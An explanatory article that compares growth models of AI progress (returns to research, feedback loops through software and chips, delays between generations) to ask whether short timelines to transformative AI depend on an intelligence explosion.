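# Do short AI timelines require an intelligence explosion? Accelerating and limiting forces in AI progress

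## What short timelines and explosive growth mean

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, which would change the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters with short timelines expect it, or a threshold close to it, within roughly five years. Many of them expect this because AI systems already help with the research that produces better AI systems, and each improvement should make the next one come sooner. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, whether or not humans remain involved, and they call the rapidly accelerating growth it might produce an intelligence explosion.

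If a short timeline depends on an intelligence explosion, evidence against accelerating growth is also evidence against transformative AI arriving early. If fast progress at a constant pace would also be enough, a forecaster can doubt the explosion and still expect transformative AI soon.

### Good's argument and its descendants

The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument assumes that the machine already exists, so it has no bearing on when anybody will build it. "Unquestionably" is also too strong,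 as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if research is held up by an input that AI cannot supply.

Later writers have the feedback start earlier. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts it as recursive self-improvement even when humans still do almost all of the work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and co-authors, superintelligence transforms the world within a few years, and much of the speed comes from AI systems that take over AI research. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls the scenario the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise. Feedback that begins before the threshold can bring the date forward, so the date can depend on the same process that drives the explosion.

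Some writers also conflate short timelines with explosive growth by treating an explosion as a continuation of current trends. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts about 60% odds on growth of the kind in *AI 2027*, because "it follows if trends continue at anything like current rates". But a trend that continues at its current rate is steady growth. An explosion requires a further premise, that at some point AI becomes good enough at research to raise the rate itself. That premise may well be true, but it needs its own evidence.

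The vocabulary does not help. Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, associates "slow takeoff" with linear or exponential growth. Yet an exponential that doubles every four months multiplies by eight in a year, which few people would call slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* keeps the two apart: it treats an early date with a gradual curve as a coherent scenario, and attributes to OpenAI the view that this is the safest one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work.)

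### Date and shape

The date of arrival depends on the distance left and on the speed over that distance. The shape of the curve is a matter of how the speed changes along the way. Ord starts from the equation that economists commonly use, in which a measure of capability *A* grows at a rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*.

When *p* = 0, *A* grows linearly, by the same amount every year. When *p* = 1, it grows exponentially, by the same proportion every year, so each doubling takes the same time. "Steady progress" means exponential growth. When *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date, which is an explosion in the strict mathematical sense.

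That equation leaves out growth that is superexponential, with ever shorter doublings, but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, *A* follows roughly *e*^(0.05*t*²), which eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every moment. Ord also knows of no one in the field who expects a literal infinity. The claim is only that a curve heading to infinity at a finite date might fit well for a while, until something outside the equation changes the growth.

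If a threshold lies six doublings away, a curve that doubles every four months reaches it in 24 months. A second curve, whose first doubling takes 12 months and whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before (10.8 months, then 9.7, 8.7, 7.9 and 7.1), reaches it in about 56 months. This slower curve is the explosive one, because its doubling times never add up to more than 120 months, however many are included, so it passes every finite level within ten years. It overtakes the steady curve only around month 114, when both have doubled about 28 times.

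The comparison is uneven because the accelerating curve starts at a third of the other's speed. In the last column of the table, it starts at the same speed.

| Doublings to the threshold | Months at a steady 4 per doubling | Months if the first takes 12 and each later one 10% less | Months if the first takes 4 and each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 56 | 19 |
| 12 | 48 | 86 | 29 |
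| 20 | 80 | 105 | 35 |
| 30 | 120 | 115 | 38 |

For a given starting pace, acceleration always brings the date forward, by an amount that depends on how many doublings remain. It saves five months over six doublings, and over twenty it cuts the time from almost seven years to less than three. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI is a few doublings away hardly needs an explosion to predict an early date, while one who thinks it is twenty away needs either acceleration or a much faster pace from the start.

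AGI could arrive early even if progress is slowing. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the present research paradigm. He places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at 0.8, and each step is harder than the last. He set the baseline pace so that, without any feedback from AI to research, the model reaches AGI after 24 years, matching a survey date of 2050. The waiting time is inversely proportional to the pace, so at five times the pace AGI arrives in under five years, still without feedback and with progress slowing throughout. The thresholds and the pace are illustrative, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that an early date and an explosion are logically independent.

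### The choice of measure

So far *A* has been "some measure", but the choice of measure can change the shape of the growth curve. For example, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo ratings that programmers and players use. As Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially.

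Three measures recur in the debate about AI:

- The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the working time that a skilled human needs for the task.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.
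- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a better algorithm needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute doubles.

Time horizons are measured in minutes and hours, so it makes sense to say they double. ECI points behave more like Elo points. Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the score when they need a quantity that can grow proportionally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ten-point gain in ECI corresponds to a fourfold longer time horizon, and that the best models gain ten points a year. Their ECI scores then rise in a straight line, while their time horizon grows from one hour to four, then sixteen, then sixty-four. The same progress can therefore be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure.

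Effective compute is related to ECI in a similar way. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors (1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment, 3 for more efficient algorithms) and round the product down to tenfold growth a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope from Epoch's data that works out at about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Together, these estimates imply that ECI would rise linearly by about 15 points a year. The calculation assumes that a gain in algorithms is worth as much as an equal gain in compute, which Cunningham and colleagues regard as uncertain. It also doesn't show how much more useful each additional point makes a model. Genewein and colleagues conclude that continued exponential growth in effective compute could mean linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth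 or anything in between.

If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, which is the strict kind of explosion, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that taking logarithms can slow other superexponential growth, since the curve with monthly gains of 10%, 20% and 30% becomes quadratic. Even a strict explosion disappears on a scale with a maximum, such as reliability. Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity as reliability reaches 100%. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, but a system could have that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. So even a literal explosion in time horizons would not by itself amount to transformative AI.

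### Before and after automated AI research

Progress toward transformative AI divides naturally into two periods, before and after AI can do AI research unaided. In the first, progress still depends on human researchers, with growing help from AI. In the second, the researchers can be software, and a laboratory can add more of them by running more chips or making the software more efficient. Good's argument concerns only the second period.

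More chips, more money and better tools might carry AI to automated research at a constant rate, without an explosion beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on AI that could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't specify whether progress would accelerate before then. They also cite a METR study of August 2025 in which forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) gave it 8%. One could accept both Clark's estimate and the superforecasters' without contradiction.

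An explosion also might not follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two conditions that Good's argument combines. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress in capabilities speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Research can be automatable without accelerating, because the rising difficulty of finding new ideas can outweigh the extra labour. Even if it accelerates, the gains may stay narrow. AI might improve quickly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but more slowly at the broader abilities the economy needs, because these require data that nobody has collected. There would then be an explosion in AI research without transformative AI soon after.

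The reverse is also possible. Genewein and colleagues consider what happens if the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, with no further breakthroughs in what the best models can do. A workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. They expect this alone to affect job markets, education and politics. Cheap copies of present abilities probably would not add up to another industrial revolution, but the example shows a large economic effect with no feedback from AI to AI research.

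Feedback shortens the later part of the path to superintelligence more than the earlier part, because it compounds. Burtsev's scenarios show this clearly, although he divides the path at AGI, a somewhat different milestone from automated research. Feedback too weak to amplify itself brings AGI forward by less than three years and superintelligence by about 22. With his strongest feedback, AGI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. Of two other scenarios, the one that reaches AGI earlier takes longer to reach superintelligence. Intense competition between rival blocs leads to AGI after about 9.0 years, compared with about 9.8 for an open research community. But the open community, where improvements spread faster between groups, needs only 2.8 more years to reach superintelligence, compared with 4.4 for the rivals.

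### Forces on the pace

Several forces speed up AI progress. More compute allows larger training runs and more experiments. More money, from investors and sales of AI products, buys chips, data and staff. AI systems also add research labour, which improves with each new model. Of these forces, only AI research labour can directly strengthen itself, because AI systems can help develop the better models that do later research.

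Other forces hold progress back. Diminishing returns mean that each further improvement requires more research effort than the last. When compute is scarce, human and AI researchers have more ideas than they can test. Delays between an improvement and its use in the next system limit how fast gains can build on one another. People could also slow progress deliberately, and the measures Ord lists include speed limits on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches to self-improvement.

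## Growth models: AI feedback against diminishing returns

Economists use a model in which more researchers speed up progress while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies, and much of the formal work on an intelligence explosion adapts it to AI. Researchers can use the adapted model to find the conditions under which AI research would keep accelerating, and to estimate roughly how much that acceleration would affect a timeline of only a few years.

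### The basic model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a given AI system. The growth rate of *A* is

*g* = *c* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*),

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent *λ* describes how much extra labour helps. If *λ* = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes", so *λ* is usually below 1. The exponent *β* describes how quickly returns diminish. If *β* = 0.5, the growth rate a team of constant size can achieve falls by about 29% each time software efficiency doubles, because the team has already made the easier improvements.

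Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found diminishing returns of this kind everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

For *g* to stay constant, *L*^*λ* has to grow as fast as *A*^*β*. Efficiency then doubles *λ*/*β* times for each doubling of labour, and this ratio is the returns to research, *r*. (When labour grows exponentially, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate, so *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.) Chip density doubled every two years for roughly four decades, or about 20 times, while the number of chip researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, so *r* for chips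 was roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find and *r* was still far above 1, so evidence of diminishing returns does not by itself rule out an explosion.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

*g* ∝ *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before, which leaves three cases:

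- If *r* is above 1, *λ* is larger than *β* and each doubling is shorter than the last, so the curve becomes vertical at a finite date.
- If *r* is exactly 1, the extra labour just makes up for the greater difficulty, and efficiency grows exponentially.
- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth never stops, but it fades.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with AI researchers who write papers. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each requires one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds eight months, however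 many doublings follow. Each doubling requires more papers than the last in both cases, but progress speeds up if the factor is below two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

### How much *r* matters to a near date

If *β* = 0.5 and the first doubling after full automation takes three months, six doublings (a 64-fold gain) take about 15 months at *r* = 1.2, 18 months at *r* = 1 and 24 months at *r* = 0.7. The explosive case (*r* = 1.2) reaches that gain less than three months before steady growth (*r* = 1) does. Its curve becomes vertical only after about 45 months.

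| *r* | Months for 6 doublings | Months for 12 | Months for 20 | Months for 6 if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15 | 25 | 34 | 30 |
| 1 | 18 | 36 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 68 | 192 | 47 |

A fading process that starts with a three-month doubling completes six doublings sooner than an explosive one that starts with a six-month doubling. In this example, the starting speed affects a near-term date more than whether *r* is above or below 1. This no longer holds over twenty doublings, which take the explosive process less than three years and the fading one sixteen.

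Six doublings, a 64-fold gain, would be a large advance. If better algorithms count for as much as more compute, that gain would add about 27 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the index rises with computing power. Only 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, from its later Claude Opus 4.8.

The example's most important assumption is its fast start. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, software efficiency triples every year, or doubles every seven and a half months. A first doubling in three months therefore assumes that automation has already made progress two and a half times as fast. Without that speedup, six doublings take about 38, 45 and 60 months. Eth and Davidson expect an even larger speedup, because soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run orders of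 magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. They guess that the doubling time of efficiency would fall from about six months to one or two. This speedup requires AI to do the research, but it happens once and doesn't require growth to keep accelerating afterwards.

They also calculate how progress could fizzle out after a very fast start. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, software capacity would grow about 30-fold in slightly less than a year, roughly matching their estimate of the current rate from software and hardware combined. If the first doubling took only three days and *r* were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at today's rate, the second about a year and a half, and the third about one year.

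How quickly growth fades depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, which can vary widely for the same *r*. With *β* = 0.5, *r* = 0.7 implies a *λ* of only 0.35, so even large additions of labour change the pace slowly. Eth and Davidson leave out the stepping-on-toes effect, in effect setting *λ* to 1, and acknowledge that this exaggerates the effect of *r*. On their assumption, six doublings, starting with one that takes three months, would take about 14 months at *r* = 1.2 and 43 months at *r* = 0.7. So the starting speed matters more than *r* when *r* is near 1 or extra labour helps little. Otherwise, a low *r* can delay reaching even a fairly close threshold by years.

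The example also assumes that *r* stays constant, that improvements take effect at once and that AI researchers have all the computing power they need for experiments. Ord shows that the curve can become vertical only if the time for each feedback cycle shrinks towards zero. The model starts at full automation, so it doesn't predict when full automation will arrive. For a forecaster who expects transformative AI within five years, most of that time may pass before full automation.

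### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from human research, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Their best evidence is Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which puts *r* at 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in terms of data rather than compute) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson consider these fields less relevant to current AI. They also get about 4 for algorithms in general by comparing algorithmic progress with the number of programmers and computer science degrees, but they warn that this figure deserves little weight.

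They then adjust their estimates of *r* upwards. Techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning, add to the gains from better training algorithms and might double *r*. New capabilities that efficiency statistics don't capture might double it again. Their best guess is that *r* lies between about 1 and 4. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and without them the range for image recognition extends well below 1.

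The data have other weaknesses. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, but those researchers also had more computing power each year. If the extra compute produced some of the progress, the true *r* for labour is lower than the estimate. The image recognition figures also describe the cost of training a system, whereas the model needs the cost of running one. Eth and Davidson reply that the two costs fell at similar rates when OpenAI measured both. Finally, economists developed the model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation might multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. Nobody knows whether *λ* and *β* would stay the same over such a range.

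*r* must fall eventually, because there is a limit to how good an algorithm a fixed set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson conclude that the sooner AI can automate its own research, the more likely an explosion is, because *r* will have had less time to fall below 1. This reverses the usual link between short timelines and explosions.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Davidson and Houlden, who put *r* at 1.2 after several adjustments, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The bottom of that range would imply much later dates than the middle. At *r* = 0.4 and *λ* = 1, six doublings would take about 70 years if the first took three months, although in practice new chips would speed up progress long before then.

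*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two effects that the basic model combines. More capable AI can perform a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI gets more done per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can substitute for the other. Recent capability progress is probably fast enough, but efficiency progress is so close to the threshold that an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether one occurs, so better data on it could greatly raise or lower the estimated odds.

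### Loops through software and chips

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and everything else except the chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

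| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new system | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | About 65% | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

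Forethought calls these figures very rough, and the odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Still, the case for the chip loops is fairly strong. Each doubling of hardware research inputs has historically brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so returns are constant even without better designs. The software and chip technology loops together have about a 75% chance of accelerating, and adding chip production raises that to about 90%.

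The loops that are most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. Chip production requires advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly, and each cycle includes building factories. In one of Forethought's scenarios, only the full set of loops is strong enough to accelerate, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024. That explosion could eventually become extremely fast, but it would have little effect within five years. Short timelines therefore depend mostly on the software loop, where an explosion is about as likely as not.

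Even a short-lived software explosion could be enough to reach a nearby threshold. In another scenario, software progress accelerates rapidly but slows down after a roughly thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, which is more than the six in the earlier example. The software limit in the table is about 40 doublings away, too far to affect a nearby threshold.

### The strength of feedback today

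Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research. They describe each loop as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For the software loop there are three:

- The first is *r*, the gain in software efficiency from more research effort.
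- The second is the gain in research effort from more capable AI.
- The third is the gain in capability from more efficient software.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with a constant number of people and chips. In the basic model, doubling efficiency doubles the research labour, so the second and third factors multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to *r* > 1. When people are still part of the research process, all three factors must be estimated.

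For the first, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. For the third, they use the historical relationship between training compute and ECI scores. With these two values, feedback sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for feedback to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

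The actual figure appears to be lower. In early 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI sped up engineers. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is probably not self-sustaining currently, and they consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high.

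The result is sensitive to its inputs. The table shows what their formula gives for other values they report or discuss. The last column is calculated from unrounded numbers.

| Inputs | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain achieved | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples yearly, uplift of 4 | 15% | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Same, but uplift of 2 | 15% | 4% | 3.6 times |
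| Same, but uplift of 1.4 | 15% | 2% | 7.3 times |
| Same, uplift of 4 on a third of research inputs | 15% | 3% | 5.3 times |
| Efficiency grows tenfold yearly, uplift of 4 | 7% | 9% | Already strong enough |

The uplifts of 1.4 and 2 come from a METR survey of technical workers. The fourth row accounts for AI mainly speeding up labour, since one estimate attributes only about a third of the cost of developing models to researchers' salaries. The last row uses a recent estimate of software progress across all of AI development, which reverses the conclusion. This row may be too favourable because it combines a new figure for progress with older figures for research inputs, and those inputs have probably grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress has not kept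 up with such increases, *r* is lower than in this calculation.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the fourfold uplift had all come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is strengthening. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

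### Naam, Garicano and Imas

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, sees the loop as much further from the threshold. He argued in September 2026 that AI self-improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects AI to do its own research eventually, but thinks diminishing returns would remain and a runaway process would require a major conceptual breakthrough. He also cites OpenAI's internal records, in which models handled only short research tasks reliably without help.

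The third and fourth rows of the table both fall inside his range, although the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a shortfall of less than a factor of two, far below it. An uplift of 1.4 gives a shortfall of about seven, and an uplift of 4 that applies only to labour's share of the work gives about five. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore be about how much AI speeds up research as a whole, which nobody has measured well.

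OpenAI's records show how little research AI can currently do alone. They are weaker evidence about what would happen after automation, when the share of work AI can do would no longer be the constraint. Naam's argument about that period relies on diminishing returns, and it holds only if returns diminish fast enough to outweigh the extra labour. The history of chips shows that diminishing returns can be severe while *r* stays well above 1.

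*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) offers evidence that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems diminish quickly and may stop. In the basic model, this corresponds to a low *λ*. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that fits the same pattern, in which agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

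Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers may lose less to duplicated work than people do, because AI copies can share databases in a way that humans cannot share memories. Experiments with many copies of one model also don't measure the effect of better models, which might find improvements that any number of weaker copies would miss. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that new results could change his conclusion.

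The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has become more expensive. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Higher costs are good evidence that *β* is above zero, but whether *r* is below 1 depends on how much harder ideas are getting to find compared with how much extra research labour each improvement provides. The price of an ECI point could also rise even if software research had no diminishing returns, because on the slope used earlier each point takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before. Spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing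 price index fits AI research, because the price of compute falls rapidly while wages do not. Falling compute prices mean that real effort has grown faster than spending, which would lower *r* and strengthen Garicano and Imas's case. Rising salaries would have the opposite effect.

### Feedback below the threshold

A feedback loop that cannot sustain itself still speeds up progress as long as people keep adding researchers and chips. The growth from these outside inputs adds to research effort, which produces more growth, which adds to research effort again. If the product of the elasticities is *x*, and *x* is below 1, the growth rate eventually settles at 1/(1 − *x*) times the rate that the outside inputs alone would produce.

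The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies an *x* of about 0.56, which would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback. If Naam's figure refers to the same product, *x* is between 0.1 and 0.2 and progress ends up only 11% to 25% faster. In both cases growth settles into a steady exponential, so a feedback loop can speed up progress substantially even if it is too weak to cause an explosion. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that METR found a rough doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which is consistent with such a loop but might also be the early part of an explosion.

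The steady state depends on the outside inputs, so if spending on chips and staff stopped growing, progress would gradually fade. But AI can help pay for these inputs. Cunningham and colleagues add loops in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn make AI more capable. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. The strengths of these loops add to the strength of the software loop, so together they could pass the threshold even if each falls short. Estimating their strengths would require five more elasticities, and there is little or no data on most of them. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower. For now, AI companies pay for much of their expansion with investors' money rather than revenue.

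### Growth spurts and narrow gains

Any acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model development much more than others, so the parts that improve least will limit overall progress. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten, the total falls by 45%. Eliminating that process's compute entirely would cut the total by only 50%, which is a single doubling of efficiency. Some improvements also have low ceilings. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already half as efficient as it could be, research can at most double its efficiency. The result would be a growth spurt, which looks explosive until the easy improvements run out. A spurt might still be long enough to reach a threshold only a few doublings away.

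A bigger difficulty for short timelines is that the gains may stay narrow. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the condition for software progress to accelerate does not depend on broad capabilities. Those capabilities accelerate too only if software progress continues to carry over to them at a sufficient rate. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and Naam likewise expects superhuman AI first in fields where computers can check the answers.

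*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, extends this objection. It argues that a country could not get rich by training most of its people in mathematics and selling their advice, because demand is too small and mathematical skill helps too little in other jobs. Large AI gains in mathematics and coding might likewise have only a modest effect on the economy. The essay adds that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to rise if AI had made programmers much more productive. This evidence is not conclusive, because total pay could stay flat or fall while output grows if AI replaces some programmers. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could become broad. An AI system that optimises algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in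 use, and either would help with work where data is scarce.

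## Growth models with delays and scarce experiment compute

The basic model assumes that better software speeds up research immediately and that more researchers always mean more progress. In practice, a laboratory must train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next one, and researchers must run their experiments on a limited stock of chips. Both constraints make an explosion less likely. How long they delay transformative AI depends on how far away it is and how much of a speedup they still allow.

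### Generation time

Ord calls the time needed for one trip around the feedback loop its "generation time". An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Improvements to pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, take months to reach the next model. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

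Suppose that every generation takes three months. The first generation doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. After a year capability is 2 × 4 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 times higher, and if the pattern continues, it is about 69 billion times higher after two years. The doubling time falls from three months in the first generation to three weeks in the fourth. Yet capability never becomes infinite, even with larger gains, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each multiplies capability by a finite amount.

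Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many generations finish before then. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, and fast enough that all the generations together take a finite time. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the previous one, they all finish within a year. If they take 6 months, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on (six months divided by the generation's number), the total grows without limit and there is no such date. Ord proves that the only other condition is that the gains add up to more than any finite amount. The gains don't have to grow, so adding the same small amount in every generation is enough if the generations shorten quickly.

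Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described such a process in 1985. If AI did the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. But this would soon require chip companies to develop and manufacture each new generation in days, and later in seconds. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

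Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop would by default produce growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Only a narrow range of continuous growth equations produces this kind of growth. One example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, in which log *A* grows exponentially. He suggests that this could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. But when feedback comes in generations of fixed length, any loop whose gains rise more than proportionally with capability grows this way.

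Ord also sketches how such growth might end. As AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth might become exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and level off only when capability approaches some limit.

Adding a delay to the basic model shows how the delay could affect a near date. In the earlier example, *β* = 0.5 and the first doubling would take three months without a delay. The version with a delay assumes that better software joins the research workforce only every six months, while ideas get harder to find continuously.

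| *r* | Months for 6 doublings without a delay | Months with six-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15 | 21 |
| 1 | 18 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 28 |

The delay adds four to six months to the time needed for six doublings. For twenty doublings, it adds 20 months in the *r* = 1.2 case, because that case depends most on rapid feedback. Without a delay, the efficiency curve in that case becomes vertical after about 45 months. With six-month generations, efficiency at that point is about 47,000 times its starting level.

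### When a change of regime becomes visible

Burtsev builds the delay into the growth equation itself. Let *x* be research capability, measured by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen on a logarithmic scale. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *b* · *f*(*x*(*t*)) · *e*^(Φ(*x*(*t* − *τ*))).

Here *b* is the baseline pace of research, *f* falls as research gets harder, and Φ measures how much AI helps. That help depends on AI capability a time *τ* earlier, because improvements take that long to become better research tools.

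Whether the loop amplifies itself depends on what Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number,

*R* = *χa*/*h*,

where *a* is the potential gain in research productivity from a small increase in capability, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment, and *h* is the rate at which research gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. If *R* is below 1, its effect fades. The pace *b* does not appear in the formula, so a laboratory with enough staff and chips can progress very quickly while *R* is below 1, and a poorly funded one can progress slowly while it is above.

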